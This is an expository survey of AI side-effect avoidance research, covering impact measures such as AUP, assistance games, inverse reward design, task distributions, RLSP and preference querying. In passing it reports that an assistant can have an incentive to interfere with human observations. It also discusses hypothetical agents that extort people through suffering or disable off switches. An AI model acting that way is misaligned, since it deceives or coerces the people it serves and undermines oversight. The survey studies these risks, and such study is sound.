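The agent in the restaurant ignores the fact that the diner is reaching for the dish. People usually reach for food because they want to eat it, so the reach is evidence about the reward. Suppose that $q$ starts at 0.5, and that a person reaches for the dish with a probability of 0.95 if eating it is right and 0.05 if it isn't. After seeing the diner reach, the agent should lower $q$ to 0.05. This is below $1/11$, so the agent leaves the dish alone without needing a baseline.

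Inference of this kind can therefore sometimes supply the missing reason. A filter with an inaction baseline treats the diner's meal and a fire in the kitchen alike, because both would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that learned from people's behaviour could tell them apart, because it would see the diner reach for the dish and the cook reach for the extinguisher.

The delayed game cannot provide such evidence, because the human does nothing until the announcement. Using this evidence would require a more general *assistance game*, in which the human acts in the same world and the agent learns about the shared reward from the human's actions. This raises several new difficulties.

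The diner may not be the person whose reward counts. An assistance game usually has a single human, here perhaps the restaurant's owner, and the diner's appetite is evidence about what the owner wants only if the owner wants diners to be fed. Many events also don't result from anyone's choice. If an ice sculpture is melting in the sun, the agent can't infer from anyone's choice whether to let it melt, and an agent that tries to preserve future options will carry it to the freezer.

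Even a clear signal can fail to change the agent's mind. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The human wants one of two shapes. For this shape, the next block has to go at the side, while for the other shape it could go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human acts like an expert working alone, who picks at random among equally good moves. If the robot initially gives the human's shape a probability of $b$, then seeing the human place a block at the side raises it to

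$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ the result is 0.46. The robot still considers the other shape more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human starts with the block on top, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no move by the human can prevent this.

In the paper, the robot addresses this problem by assuming that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. A human who wanted the other shape could have put the block on top, so the robot can clearly infer the intended shape from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning is enough in games where the human has a distinguishable move for each goal. However, their test is a small block-building task, and the assumption does not hold for a diner reaching for sushi, who is not trying to teach the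 robot anything.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an assistant that learns from people can also have an incentive to interfere with what they observe, even though it shares their reward. One cause is human error. The assistant may do better by interfering if the human follows a standard model of noisy choice, in which better options are only more likely to be chosen. So an agent whose inference about rewards gives it a reason to leave the dish alone can still have a reason to interfere with the human's observations.

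People may not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who is still finding out. The person repeatedly chooses among several options and sees how rewarding each choice was, while the robot sees only the choices. People who earn more reward than others when alone don't always earn more with the robot's help, because a choice can also help by informing the robot. That people may still be learning their preferences undermines the idea, in the delayed game, that someone already knows $R$ and just hasn't announced it yet. If people learn what they like by trying things, what they eventually announce depends on the agent leaving them things to try.

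Learning from behaviour also brings back the computational difficulty that the fixed chance of revelation had removed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant observes only the human's actions. The guarantee compares the human and assistant's total reward with what the best joint policies would have earned. It does not rule out interference by an assistant that has inferred the wrong reward.

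### Tests on rewards the agents never saw

Turner's thesis uses the game to evaluate existing agents in two of the five gridworlds from the earlier work on AUP. Options has the box and the corner, and in Damage the agent can bump into a pacing person.

A plain agent maximized only the reward for reaching the goal, while an AUP agent also had a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary rewards. Each agent followed its usual policy for ten steps. The experimenters then revealed a reward that neither agent had trained on and calculated each agent's *delayed specification score*, the return from those ten steps plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached. The discount factor was 0.996, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 250.

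| Revealed reward | Result | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards | Share on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| | Mean advantage of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| | Median advantage of AUP | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| True reward | Advantage of AUP | 472 | 495 |
| Negated true reward | Advantage of AUP | −2 | −20 |

The true reward was 1 for being at the goal and −2 for having caused the side effect. A penalty of 2 at every future step adds up to 500 after discounting, which accounts for nearly all of AUP's advantage in that row. The row therefore mostly confirms what was already known, that AUP avoids these side effects.

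The negated reward is more informative. It rewards the agent for pushing the box into the corner or bumping into the person, and AUP had done neither when the experimenters revealed it. AUP could still do so, and lost only the reward it would have collected in the meantime. In Damage, for example, it lost 20, or 2 per step for ten steps. When the true reward was revealed instead, the plain agent had already caused damage that it could not undo. This difference is the best support in these tests for keeping options open, since doing so helped whichever reward the designer turned out to want.

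On random rewards, AUP's advantage was modest in Options and practically absent in Damage, and the thesis doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that random rewards are insensitive to lost options. Each state's reward was an independent random number between 0 and 1, so an agent with a long future does best to find the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. With 100 states, the highest reward averages 0.990. With 50, it still averages 0.980. Losing half the reachable states would then lower the agent's total reward by only about 2.4 points out of 250. If the agent can move around as freely after bumping into the person as before, the test has little to detect.

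The random rewards were also the most favourable kind for AUP, because its auxiliary rewards came from the same distribution, so an advantage on only 49% of them is a weak result. The tests show that AUP's behaviour often scores well in the delayed game, but they don't measure how close AUP comes to the best possible score, because neither agent had trained to solve that game.

### Averaging and worst-case planning

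The delayed game averages over rewards, whereas an earlier approach to the same uncertainty, *inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), makes the agent cautious about the worst case. This approach treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer had particular situations in mind, so the written reward is informative mainly about those situations.

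Their example is a robot whose designer expects dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the designer never considered. To work out what she would have wanted, it uses a model of how designers choose rewards:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(c\; \mathbb{E}[\text{return under } r^* \text{ in training, if the robot follows } \tilde r\,]\big)$$

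Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ is the true one, and $c$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for $r^*$. There was no lava in training, so a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot should treat the evidence as supporting both equally. Unlike a uniform distribution over goals, the resulting distribution is narrower where the designer gave guidance.

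Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward would waste this knowledge, because it gives the same behaviour as planning with the mean reward. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its mean is 0, and the robot drives straight across. In the delayed game, the two are equivalent only when $p = 0$. When the robot expects to learn the true reward, driving into lava also destroys its ability to act on what it learns, which lowers the average optimal value. But a robot that averages is cautious only to avoid expected losses, and it becomes less cautious the less it expects to be corrected.

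Their robot instead draws a sample of possible rewards and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. In gridworlds where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. The method worked well even when the robot had no label for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers describing each square. It worked less well when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets first labelled the squares. These labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the robot to find rewards that fitted the behaviour in training. Letting the worst case vary from step to step was more reliable than choosing one worst reward for the whole path, probably because a small sample rarely contains a single reward that assigns low values to every kind of ground.

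Worst-case planning needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which action it selects. Suppose a steady action yields 5 under both possible rewards, while a risky one yields 8 under one and 1 under the other. The steady action has the better worst case, 5 rather than 1. Measured relative to the risky action, however, the steady action scores −3 or +4 and the risky one always scores 0, so the risky action has the better worst case. An agent that maximizes the average score picks the steady action in both cases.

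Unlike averaging, this gives the agent a reason not to interfere. If the reference point in the restaurant is letting the belt run, that option scores 0. Holding the dish back is worse than this if the diner ought to eat, so its worst-case score is negative. The agent therefore leaves the dish alone even when the two rewards are equally likely. Penalties that count only losses are pessimistic in a similar way, because they don't let a gain on one task compensate for a loss on another.

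Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not use the reference point for this purpose. They compared three reference points, including the value of the starting state, which tends to keep a very uncertain robot where it is. The average conditions seen in training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test worlds. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, so the designer still has to choose the reference point.

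Pessimism can also make a robot miss good outcomes. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar avoids lava, but it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. When inaction is the reference point, the same rule would stop a robot from catching a falling vase if even one of its sampled rewards favoured broken vases.

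## What a task distribution assumes about human values

An agent that keeps options open needs a set of possible future goals. Krakovna and colleagues use the simplest set, in which every state of the environment is an equally likely goal. They want to replace the hard problem of defining side effects with the easier one of defining future tasks, and a uniform distribution defines those tasks automatically. It also appears neutral about human values because it ranks no outcome above another. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim that it is neutral, and they suggest learning the distribution from people as future work. But a designer who chooses a uniform distribution because she doesn't know what people want is relying on it to be neutral.

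*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), the paper version of the delayed specification game, describes a negative side effect as one that reduces the potential value for the unknown true reward. This suggests that a task distribution is good if the average value over its tasks drops whenever the true reward becomes harder to earn. A uniform distribution meets this standard only if four assumptions about what people value hold: complete states are suitable goals, they matter about equally, the designer's description divides the world into states in the right places, and nothing matters except the state in which a task ends.

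### Goals that need a broken vase

If every state is a goal, the goals include states nobody would ask for. A household robot then gets equal credit for being able to flood the bathroom and being able to run a bath. In the vase room with four goals, two required a broken vase.

Let $q$ be the share of future goals that need an intact vase, divided equally between standing at the start and standing at the finish. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no baseline, the two ways of ending the task score

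$$\text{vase intact: } 0.828\,q + 0.81\,(1-q) \qquad \text{vase broken: } 0.905\,(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ these are the earlier scores of 0.819 and 0.4525. When $q$ is below about 0.10, the ending with the broken vase scores higher, because the robot is then closer to the goals that need the vase broken. The future-task reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to break it.

An idle baseline prevents this. If the reference agent stays at the start, both endings are worth 0.81 for the goals with a broken vase, so those goals cancel out. The goals with an intact vase make the intact ending worth $0.656\,q$ more. This difference is never negative, but it approaches zero as $q$ does.

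| Share $q$ | Lead of the intact ending, no baseline | Lead with an idle baseline | Weight $\beta$ needed with an idle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.328 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.164 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 | 0.066 | 3.13 |
| 0.01 | −0.086 | 0.007 | none is enough |

The last column uses the full formula, which also counts the states along the way. When $q$ is below about 0.02, no weight makes the robot go around the vase. On the detour, the robot is briefly further from the goals in which the vase is broken than it would have been at the start, and this small loss outweighs the gain from keeping the vase intact. So the baseline stops the robot from being rewarded for breaking things, but it gives the robot a reason to be careful only if enough of the goals need the vase.

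### How finely the description divides the world

A designer can make $q$ very small without meaning to. Suppose that her description has one state for an intact vase and $m$ states for a broken one, depending on where the pieces lie. Suppose also that the robot can push the pieces from any arrangement into any other, and ignore the time this takes. If all arrangements are equally likely goals, then

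$$q = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

Nine arrangements are enough to bring $q$ down to 0.10, where the broken vase starts to score higher without a baseline. A camera could distinguish far more. With 999 arrangements, $q$ is 0.001, and even with an idle baseline the intact vase scores less than 0.001 higher than the broken one. A better camera can therefore make breaking the vase matter less to the score, even if nobody decided that the vase was unimportant.

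Philosophers of probability know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how one counts the possibilities.

But finer descriptions don't always make damage look smaller. If the pieces stay where they fall, a robot with an intact vase can still break it in any of 999 ways, while a robot with a broken vase can't change how it broke. Breaking the vase then rules out 999 of every 1,000 goals. The same description therefore makes the damage look almost zero in one room and almost total in the other, even though the owner may value the vase equally in both.

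A description can also be too coarse. If it records only that a vase stands on the table, a robot could break an heirloom vase and replace it with a shop-bought copy, and the recorded state would be the same as before.

On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the extreme case of a description that includes every air molecule, so that nothing could ever return to an earlier state. Krakovna answered that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward. Treating everything as a single state would be too coarse, because somebody may prefer green vases to red ones. Her rule would resolve both the shard and heirloom cases. But a designer has to know what the human reward depends on to apply it, so the description has to include the information about values that the distribution lacked.

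Krakovna hoped that an agent could acquire suitable features by learning to do household tasks. The agent would then represent objects and their properties, and combinations of these could serve as goals. This is plausible, since people choose the tasks and an agent can learn from them which distinctions matter, but she had not tried it. She was also unsure whether the goals would still need weights if the features were good.

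Lindner and colleagues discuss similar advice from Armstrong and Levinstein, who warn against overly fine features. For example, a system that forecasts demand for an online shop does better with broad totals than with a model of every customer. Lindner and colleagues see two remaining problems. Some coarse features, such as the weather, still respond to tiny disturbances. An advanced system may also do better if it can change its own features, but then the designer no longer controls how fine they are. This would be a serious problem with a uniform distribution, because a system that learned to distinguish more kinds of broken pottery could lower $q$ while it was running, without anyone changing the reward.

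### Statues of unequal worth

A reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper had in mind a museum with statues. A uniform distribution includes a task for every statue, but it can't rank the statues by value. Suppose that a room contains an ancient marble bust and a plastic "wet floor" sign, and that the description of the room has one broken state for each. Each object is intact in half of the goals, so if the robot has to knock one over, it will choose whichever saves more steps.

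The result is worse if the marble can shatter into 99 arrangements that the robot can switch between, while the plastic only snaps in two. Ignoring distances, breaking the bust now rules out 1% of the goals and breaking the sign rules out 50%, so the robot protects the sign.

Sampling makes this even less reliable. If half of all goals need the bust, a sample of ten, the size used in the 2020 experiments, has about a one in a thousand chance of containing none of those goals. If only 1% need it, that chance is 90%, so the robot would usually have no reason to avoid the bust. If someone writes a short list of tasks by hand instead, a statue that appears in none of them has a $q$ of 0.

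Equal weights also hide the difference between how likely a task is and how much it matters. Krakovna mentioned both on AXRP as reasons for weighting some goals more than others, but a task can be unlikely and still important. For example, perhaps one household task in a thousand needs the fire extinguisher. Since every future task in the paper gives the same reward of 1, that task gets a weight of 0.001 if $F$ represents only probability. If being unable to do it is 500 times as bad as being unable to do an ordinary task, its weight should be about a third of the total. Someone has to choose the factor of 500, and that choice is a value judgement.

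### Harm that is over before the next task

Some harms have no effect on the final state. Suppose a care robot can lift a patient gently, or lift her faster with a grip that hurts her for three time steps but leaves no mark. Once she is in her chair, every later task is as possible as it was before the lift.

The full formula does penalize this somewhat, because the current task might end while the patient is still in pain. Suppose half of the goals have her free of pain and the others have her in pain, which the robot could cause in one step. With an idle baseline and $\gamma = 0.9$, and ignoring all other distances, the penalty for the painful grip is about $0.024\,\beta$, compared with about $0.30\,\beta$ for breaking the vase in the vase room. If every goal required the patient to be free of pain, the penalty for the grip would only double.

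The bigger problem is that the penalty depends on how long the pain takes to fade. A pinprick and agony get the same penalty if both are over in three steps. If the state description doesn't record pain, the penalty is zero. Changing the weights on end states can't fix this, because an end state doesn't record what the patient went through to reach it. The designer would need a reward that counts each painful step, and for pain during the lift itself, that reward would have to be part of the current task.

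In forum debates about impact measures, critics have raised a more extreme case, in which an agent briefly causes terrible suffering, perhaps to extort someone. Defenders of AUP replied that the agent would expect people to switch it off, which would change what it could achieve and so incur a penalty. This works only if people find out and are still able to switch it off. The defenders also said that preventing temporary harm would be a bonus, and that an impact measure is mainly meant to prevent damage from which people can't recover. That is a reasonable purpose, but it is much narrower than preventing side effects, because it leaves out temporary suffering like the patient's.

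### A little poison or a lot of oxygen

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product, but some release harmless waste such as oxygen and others release poison. The controller looks for the reaction with the least waste per unit of product, even if that waste is mostly toxic. Tuning the penalty weight doesn't help, because the controller shuts the plant down if the weight is high and may still release poison if it is low.

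That penalty depends on waste, not future tasks, so the example doesn't directly count against the future-task reward. But a uniform distribution can produce the same mistake. Suppose the description has ten levels of oxygen in the air and ten levels of poison in the river, both start at the lowest level, and the controller can raise either but never lower it. All 100 combinations are then reachable. The clean reaction raises oxygen by five levels and leaves 50 combinations reachable. The toxic one raises poison by one level and leaves 90. If we ignore distances, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, so the controller chooses the toxic reaction. Adding an idle baseline doesn't change the scores, because an idle plant can still reach all 100 combinations.

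A designer who knew that oxygen was harmless could treat its ten levels as a single level. The clean reaction would then score 1 and the toxic reaction 0.9.

The controller can also get the right answer without this knowledge if the poison has enough consequences. Suppose the description also records whether each of four species in the river is alive. Any poison kills all four, and the controller could otherwise remove them one at a time. The clean reaction now leaves 125 combinations reachable and the toxic one leaves 90, so the controller prefers the clean one. With only three species, the numbers would be 85 and 90, and it would still choose poison. With a uniform distribution, the controller protects the river if living things make up enough of the description, which is a strange thing for the decision to depend on.

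The same plant might discover a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its job. Lindner and colleagues think it should use it, and point out that an impact penalty would discourage this. The future-task reward with an idle baseline would at best neither encourage nor discourage it. The controller gets no credit for goals that the idle plant can't reach, such as those with cleaner air, and it loses credit for any goals with more carbon dioxide that it can no longer reach. The designer could reward carbon capture separately, but only if she had thought of it beforehand. Lindner and colleagues grant that very good surprises may be rare, so this is probably a smaller fault than choosing the poison.

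### Why arbitrary goals might still protect the true one

The best defence of a uniform distribution is that an agent that stays able to pursue many unrelated goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one people turn out to have, even if the distribution doesn't resemble human values. Turner and colleagues hope that existing side-effect penalties lead to behaviour that is fairly insensitive to the exact distribution, and they call for theory to clarify when this is so. They think that if an agent scores well under a wide range of rewards, there is more reason to expect it to score well under an arbitrary true reward. Their tests on random rewards gave only mixed support.

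The argument is strongest for damage that affects almost everything. A fire in the kitchen rules out nearly every task there, so a designer could pick goals blindly and still give the robot a reason not to start a fire. The same is true of the river with four species. An heirloom is harder to protect because few goals depend on it.

Suppose a room has 20 features, each with two possible values, and every random goal requires particular values for three of them, chosen at random. One feature is whether the heirloom is intact. A goal has a 15% chance of involving the heirloom and a 7.5% chance of requiring it to be intact. The chance that at least one goal in the sample requires an intact heirloom is 54% with ten goals and 90% with thirty. With a hundred goals it is almost certain, although only about 7 or 8 of them would require it.

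If the heirloom isn't among the 20 features, the chance is zero no matter how many goals the designer adds. Random goals can protect the true reward only if they depend on the same features. This may help explain why a single arbitrary goal worked as well as it did in SafeLife. That goal came from the agent's view of the grid, which included the green patterns. A robot's map of the furniture wouldn't show a privacy violation or an insult, so goals drawn from that map couldn't discourage either.

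The discussion of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post, contains a defence that doesn't require choosing representative goals. The defence is that an agent without an "evil" utility function has a reason to hurt people only when this makes it more able to achieve its own goals. A penalty for becoming more able would remove that reason without any knowledge of human values. This is a good argument about an agent that seizes resources or disables its off switch, but it doesn't cover the vase, which the robot breaks because it is in the way. Breaking the vase saves the robot two steps and gains it almost no power, and the same is true of the painful grip.

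### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, another forum post, quotes a bolder claim by Turner, that impact measures might stop a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". The post is quite sceptical of using impact measures this way. The objective in Turner's claim is the agent's own, and a penalty can work for any task reward while still depending on what people care about. But many participants in these debates also wanted impact measures to be neutral about human values.

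An impact penalty is supposed to help when the designer has failed to write or learn the right reward. If the penalty depends on the same knowledge of human values as the reward, both are likely to fail together. And if a penalty could reliably identify everything people consider bad, and also which changes are good, the designer could use it as the agent's objective and would not need a separate safeguard.

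Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. Filan had asked her about a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the next year's weather. Most people wouldn't call that a side effect, but they would if an agent deliberately steered a hurricane into a city. Both events change the weather, so the distinction depends on how much people mind them.

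Krakovna also recalled an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent walking past a swimming pool knocks a bucket of water into it. Nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a great deal if it is some special kind of water. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, perhaps because the special water would differ physically from the rest. A stronger example has two identical rooms with identical vases, one that its owner treasures and one that its owner was about to throw out. A measure with no information about values has to assign the same penalty for breaking either vase, so it must be wrong about at least one.

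Such a measure can always be safe by forbidding everything. Suppose that the task reward can't exceed 1 and that the penalty is 2 for any action other than doing nothing. This penalty uses no information about values and prevents every disaster the agent could cause by acting, but it also prevents all useful work. A measure that allows some actions has to separate them from the ones it forbids, and people with different values would disagree about which actions to allow.

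Forum critics illustrated this with AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about remaining unbeaten at Go, its victory would have been a catastrophe, so a measure that allowed AlphaGo to play would rely on people not caring that much. Defenders replied that people could still beat the program afterwards, by switching it off if necessary, and that real human goals rarely take the form "this must never happen even once". On this view, true catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals.

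A critic answered with a goal that does seem to have that form, never causing an instance of extreme suffering. The defence was that people want as little suffering as possible, and that one past instance doesn't make everything afterwards worthless. That seems right, but it doesn't fix the measure, because someone who wants as little suffering as possible still wants the agent to avoid causing suffering today, whether or not the world can recover.

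The example of the identical rooms shows that a neutral measure will make mistakes, but not that the mistakes will be large. If both rooms were on fire, the two owners would agree that this was bad. The case for doing without information about values is therefore fairly good for damage that removes most options, but poor for ordinary side effects such as a broken vase. Most of the 2020 gridworlds tested ordinary side effects, using vases and boxes, but the experimenters had already chosen a description in which the vase or box was one of very few things that could change.

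Krakovna doesn't think neutrality is very important. She would include human preferences in how states are described, and perhaps in how goals are weighted. She acknowledges the objection that this may be no easier than learning human values outright, and isn't certain of the answer. A separate term for low impact might make the whole reward easier for people to interpret. Lindner and colleagues are more doubtful, because value functions that approximate what people want in every state are themselves easy to get wrong.

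However, the designer may not need a full account of what people want. One suggestion from the forum debates is to ask people how different two outcomes are instead of which is better. In the vase room, an owner could say that all 999 heaps of shards are the same to her and that an intact vase is different. The designer would then merge the heaps into one state, and $q$ would rise from 0.001 to 0.5, even though the owner never said she preferred the vase intact. Her answer wouldn't help the robot choose between the marble bust and the plastic sign, because someone would still have to tell it which one matters more.

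## Learning from people which future tasks matter

An owner who tells a robot that all heaps of shards are the same to her has given it part of a task distribution. Krakovna and colleagues left it to future work to learn the rest from human feedback. Several other methods learn from people what an agent should leave alone, or forecast what people will want next. The papers that introduced these methods did not use the results as a task distribution for preventing side effects, so each method would need a further, untested step.

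### Probability and importance

Let $p_i$ be the probability that people will want task $i$ next, and let $w_i$ be its importance, meaning how much worse off they would be if nobody could do it. The task distribution should combine the two:

$$F(i) = \frac{p_i\, w_i}{\sum_j p_j\, w_j}$$

The future-task reward depends only on the product of a task's probability and its importance, but evidence about one often doesn't help the agent estimate the other. Suppose a household robot has a record of 1,000 requests, none of which needed the fire extinguisher. The probability of needing it could still be as high as 0.003, since a task with that probability would be missing from about 5% of such records. With the earlier importance factor of 500, the extinguisher's share of $F$ could range from 0 to 60%. Even after 10,000 requests without a fire, it could range from 0 to 13%.

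The robot could instead ask the owner which of two abilities she would rather lose. She would presumably consider both how often she needs each one and how much she would miss it, so her answer reflects the product of the two. If the robot then moves to a hospital, the probability of each task changes while the importance of putting out a fire stays much the same, so a robot that has learned only the product has to start asking again.

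### The present state of the world

A vase that has stood for years beside a busy path is evidence that the people who use the path care about it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot sees only the state $s_0$ in which it starts work. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for $T$ steps, and works backwards:

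1. It describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights $\theta$ are unknown.
2. It assumes that Alice usually chose actions that earned her more reward, but sometimes made mistakes.
3. For a given $\theta$, it calculates how likely she was to leave the world as it is now, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in $s_0$:

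$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

4. It adjusts $\theta$ step by step to make $s_0$ more likely.
5. It adds the resulting reward to the one the designer wrote, and maximizes the sum.

Suppose someone would knock over a vase on 20% of her walks through a room if she were indifferent to it, and on 1% if she cared about it. A robot starts out 50% confident that she cares, then finds the vase intact. If she has walked through once, its confidence should rise to 55%, and if she has walked through ten times, to 89%. If her route never goes near the vase, she would leave it intact whether or not she cared, so the robot's confidence should stay at 50%.

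Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in small gridworlds, first assuming that the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fails | fails | passes | passes |
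| Apples to pick, with no written reward | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Train needs a battery, written reward complete | passes | passes if weight is small | passes if weight is small | passes |
| Train needs a battery, written reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The agent that was penalized for changed features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery test, Alice had already used one of two batteries to keep the train running. Both penalties treat use of the second battery as damage, whereas RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would explain the missing one almost as well. The apple test is less informative about side effects, since no penalty could give an agent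 a reason to pick apples.

The failure with the distant vase matches the calculation above. When the robot instead treated every starting position for Alice as equally likely, some simulated routes passed the vase, and the robot walked around it.

These tests relied on hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the world works. Krakovna and colleagues object that supplying features adds to the designer's burden. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned networks, and their agent reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state. This removes much of the handwork, but reproducing a skill doesn't show that an agent would leave a room undamaged.

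RLSP produces one reward, whereas $F$ requires many tasks. One could use a slower version of the algorithm, which samples $\theta$ according to its probability given $s_0$, and treat each sample as a future task. This is an inference that these experiments did not test. One weakness is that the samples differ because the robot is unsure what Alice wants, not because she wants different things on different days.

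Shah and colleagues propose an approach for future work that would fit better. It splits the learned reward into a task part, which varies between people and occasions, and a frame part, which everyone shares, such as not breaking vases. The frequency of each inferred task could then provide $p_i$, and the frame part would show what people protect whatever they are doing. The present state may also contain evidence about rare tasks that a record of requests lacks. For example, someone made the effort to hang the extinguisher on the wall, though RLSP would detect this only if $T$ reached back to when they hung it.

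### Questions about what the agent may change

The robot can also ask the user which features of the environment it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide these features into free (the robot may change them), locked (it must not) and unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes require it to open a door, in some cases after moving a box. To choose its question, the robot does the following:

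1. It plans the best route as if every unknown feature were free, and notes what that route changes. Here it is the carpet.
2. It locks different combinations of the features noted so far, plans again, and adds any new changes. Locking the carpet brings in a box and the door.
3. It stops when no combination adds anything. It never asks about a box that no plan would move.
4. It considers each question $Q$ that covers $k$ of the remaining features, and asks the one with the smallest maximum regret.

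Let $C$ be the features that really are free, and let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the best permitted plan after the user answers $Q$. The maximum regret is

$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\, C}\; \big[\,u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\,\big]$$

where $Q'$ is another question of the same size. Suppose that the robot already knows a safe but slow route, and may ask about one feature. Crossing the carpet would save six steps and going through the door would save three. If it asks about the door, it may miss the chance to use the carpet and lose six steps. If it asks about the carpet, the most it can lose is three, so it asks about the carpet. It would do this even if the carpet had a 5% chance of being free and the door a 50% chance, although asking about the door would then save 1.5 steps on average and asking about the carpet only 0.3.

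Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found the question with the smallest maximum regret. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The robot couldn't dirty a carpet without permission, so the trials measured how useful its questions were rather than how well it avoided side effects. Minimax regret also has older support. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that plans chosen by this criterion had much lower true regret than plans chosen for their worst-case reward.

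*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) adds a probability that each unknown feature is free. The robot knows no safe route and tries to find one, or show that none exists, in as few questions as possible. In one example, both routes change feature 1, which has a 50% chance of being free. One route also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3, each with a 60% chance. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because if it isn't free, neither route is safe and the robot can stop asking. Starting with feature 2 or 3, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24 on average.

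A designer could use the answers to shape a task distribution, although neither paper tries this. They could remove every future goal in which a locked feature has changed, and merge goals that differ only in a feature the user has freed. In the vase room, locking the vase would raise the share of goals that need it intact from 0.5 to 1. With an idle baseline, this would double the advantage of the careful ending, from 0.328 to 0.656. For a feature nobody has asked about, the designer could set the share of goals that need it unchanged to the probability that it is locked.

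But what an owner permits during today's task is poor evidence of what they would permit during tomorrow's. They may let the robot dirty the carpet only because a cleaner is coming in the morning. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much a side effect matters, so the robot could class both letting the cat escape and dirtying a carpet as "locked". Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that the robot in the 2020 paper stops work if it can't avoid every locked feature. Replacing the yes-or-no answers with weights would let it choose the least harmful route instead, but someone would have to supply the weights.

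### Corrections and comparisons

Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn a penalty from feedback on its actions. The agent trains a model to predict the penalty in situations nobody has judged, then replans. The designer sets a limit, called slack, on how much task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. An owner might accept some dirt on a rug, for example, if a route that kept it clean took ten times as long.

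*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also lets the agent choose how to ask. The agent can request approval of an action, a correction, a demonstration or a choice between two actions, or it can track where the person looks. It groups similar situations and asks most about groups in which earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks a format based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the person must make and how likely they are to answer. Some formats also record whether harm is mild (a penalty of 5), such as breaking a vase on carpet, or severe (a penalty of 10), such as breaking one on a hard floor.

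In four simulated worlds, this agent caused as little harm as the alternatives or less. Corrections needed the least feedback to work, while choices between two actions worked less well on their own. Where the agent couldn't avoid harm entirely, the average cost of finishing the task was much higher than for an agent that ignored side effects, rising from 36 to 49 in a street navigation world and from 36 to 63 in the vase world. Anand and Saisubramanian say that task performance did not suffer substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% increase in the vase world. A program generated the feedback in three of the worlds, and the fourth used recordings of people playing an Atari game. The method also assumes that people's feedback is accurate.

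The severity labels measure importance directly, though the experimenters chose the numbers. The labels apply only to immediate effects. A person who judges each action as it happens may approve of a robot wasting half of a greenhouse's winter fuel, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

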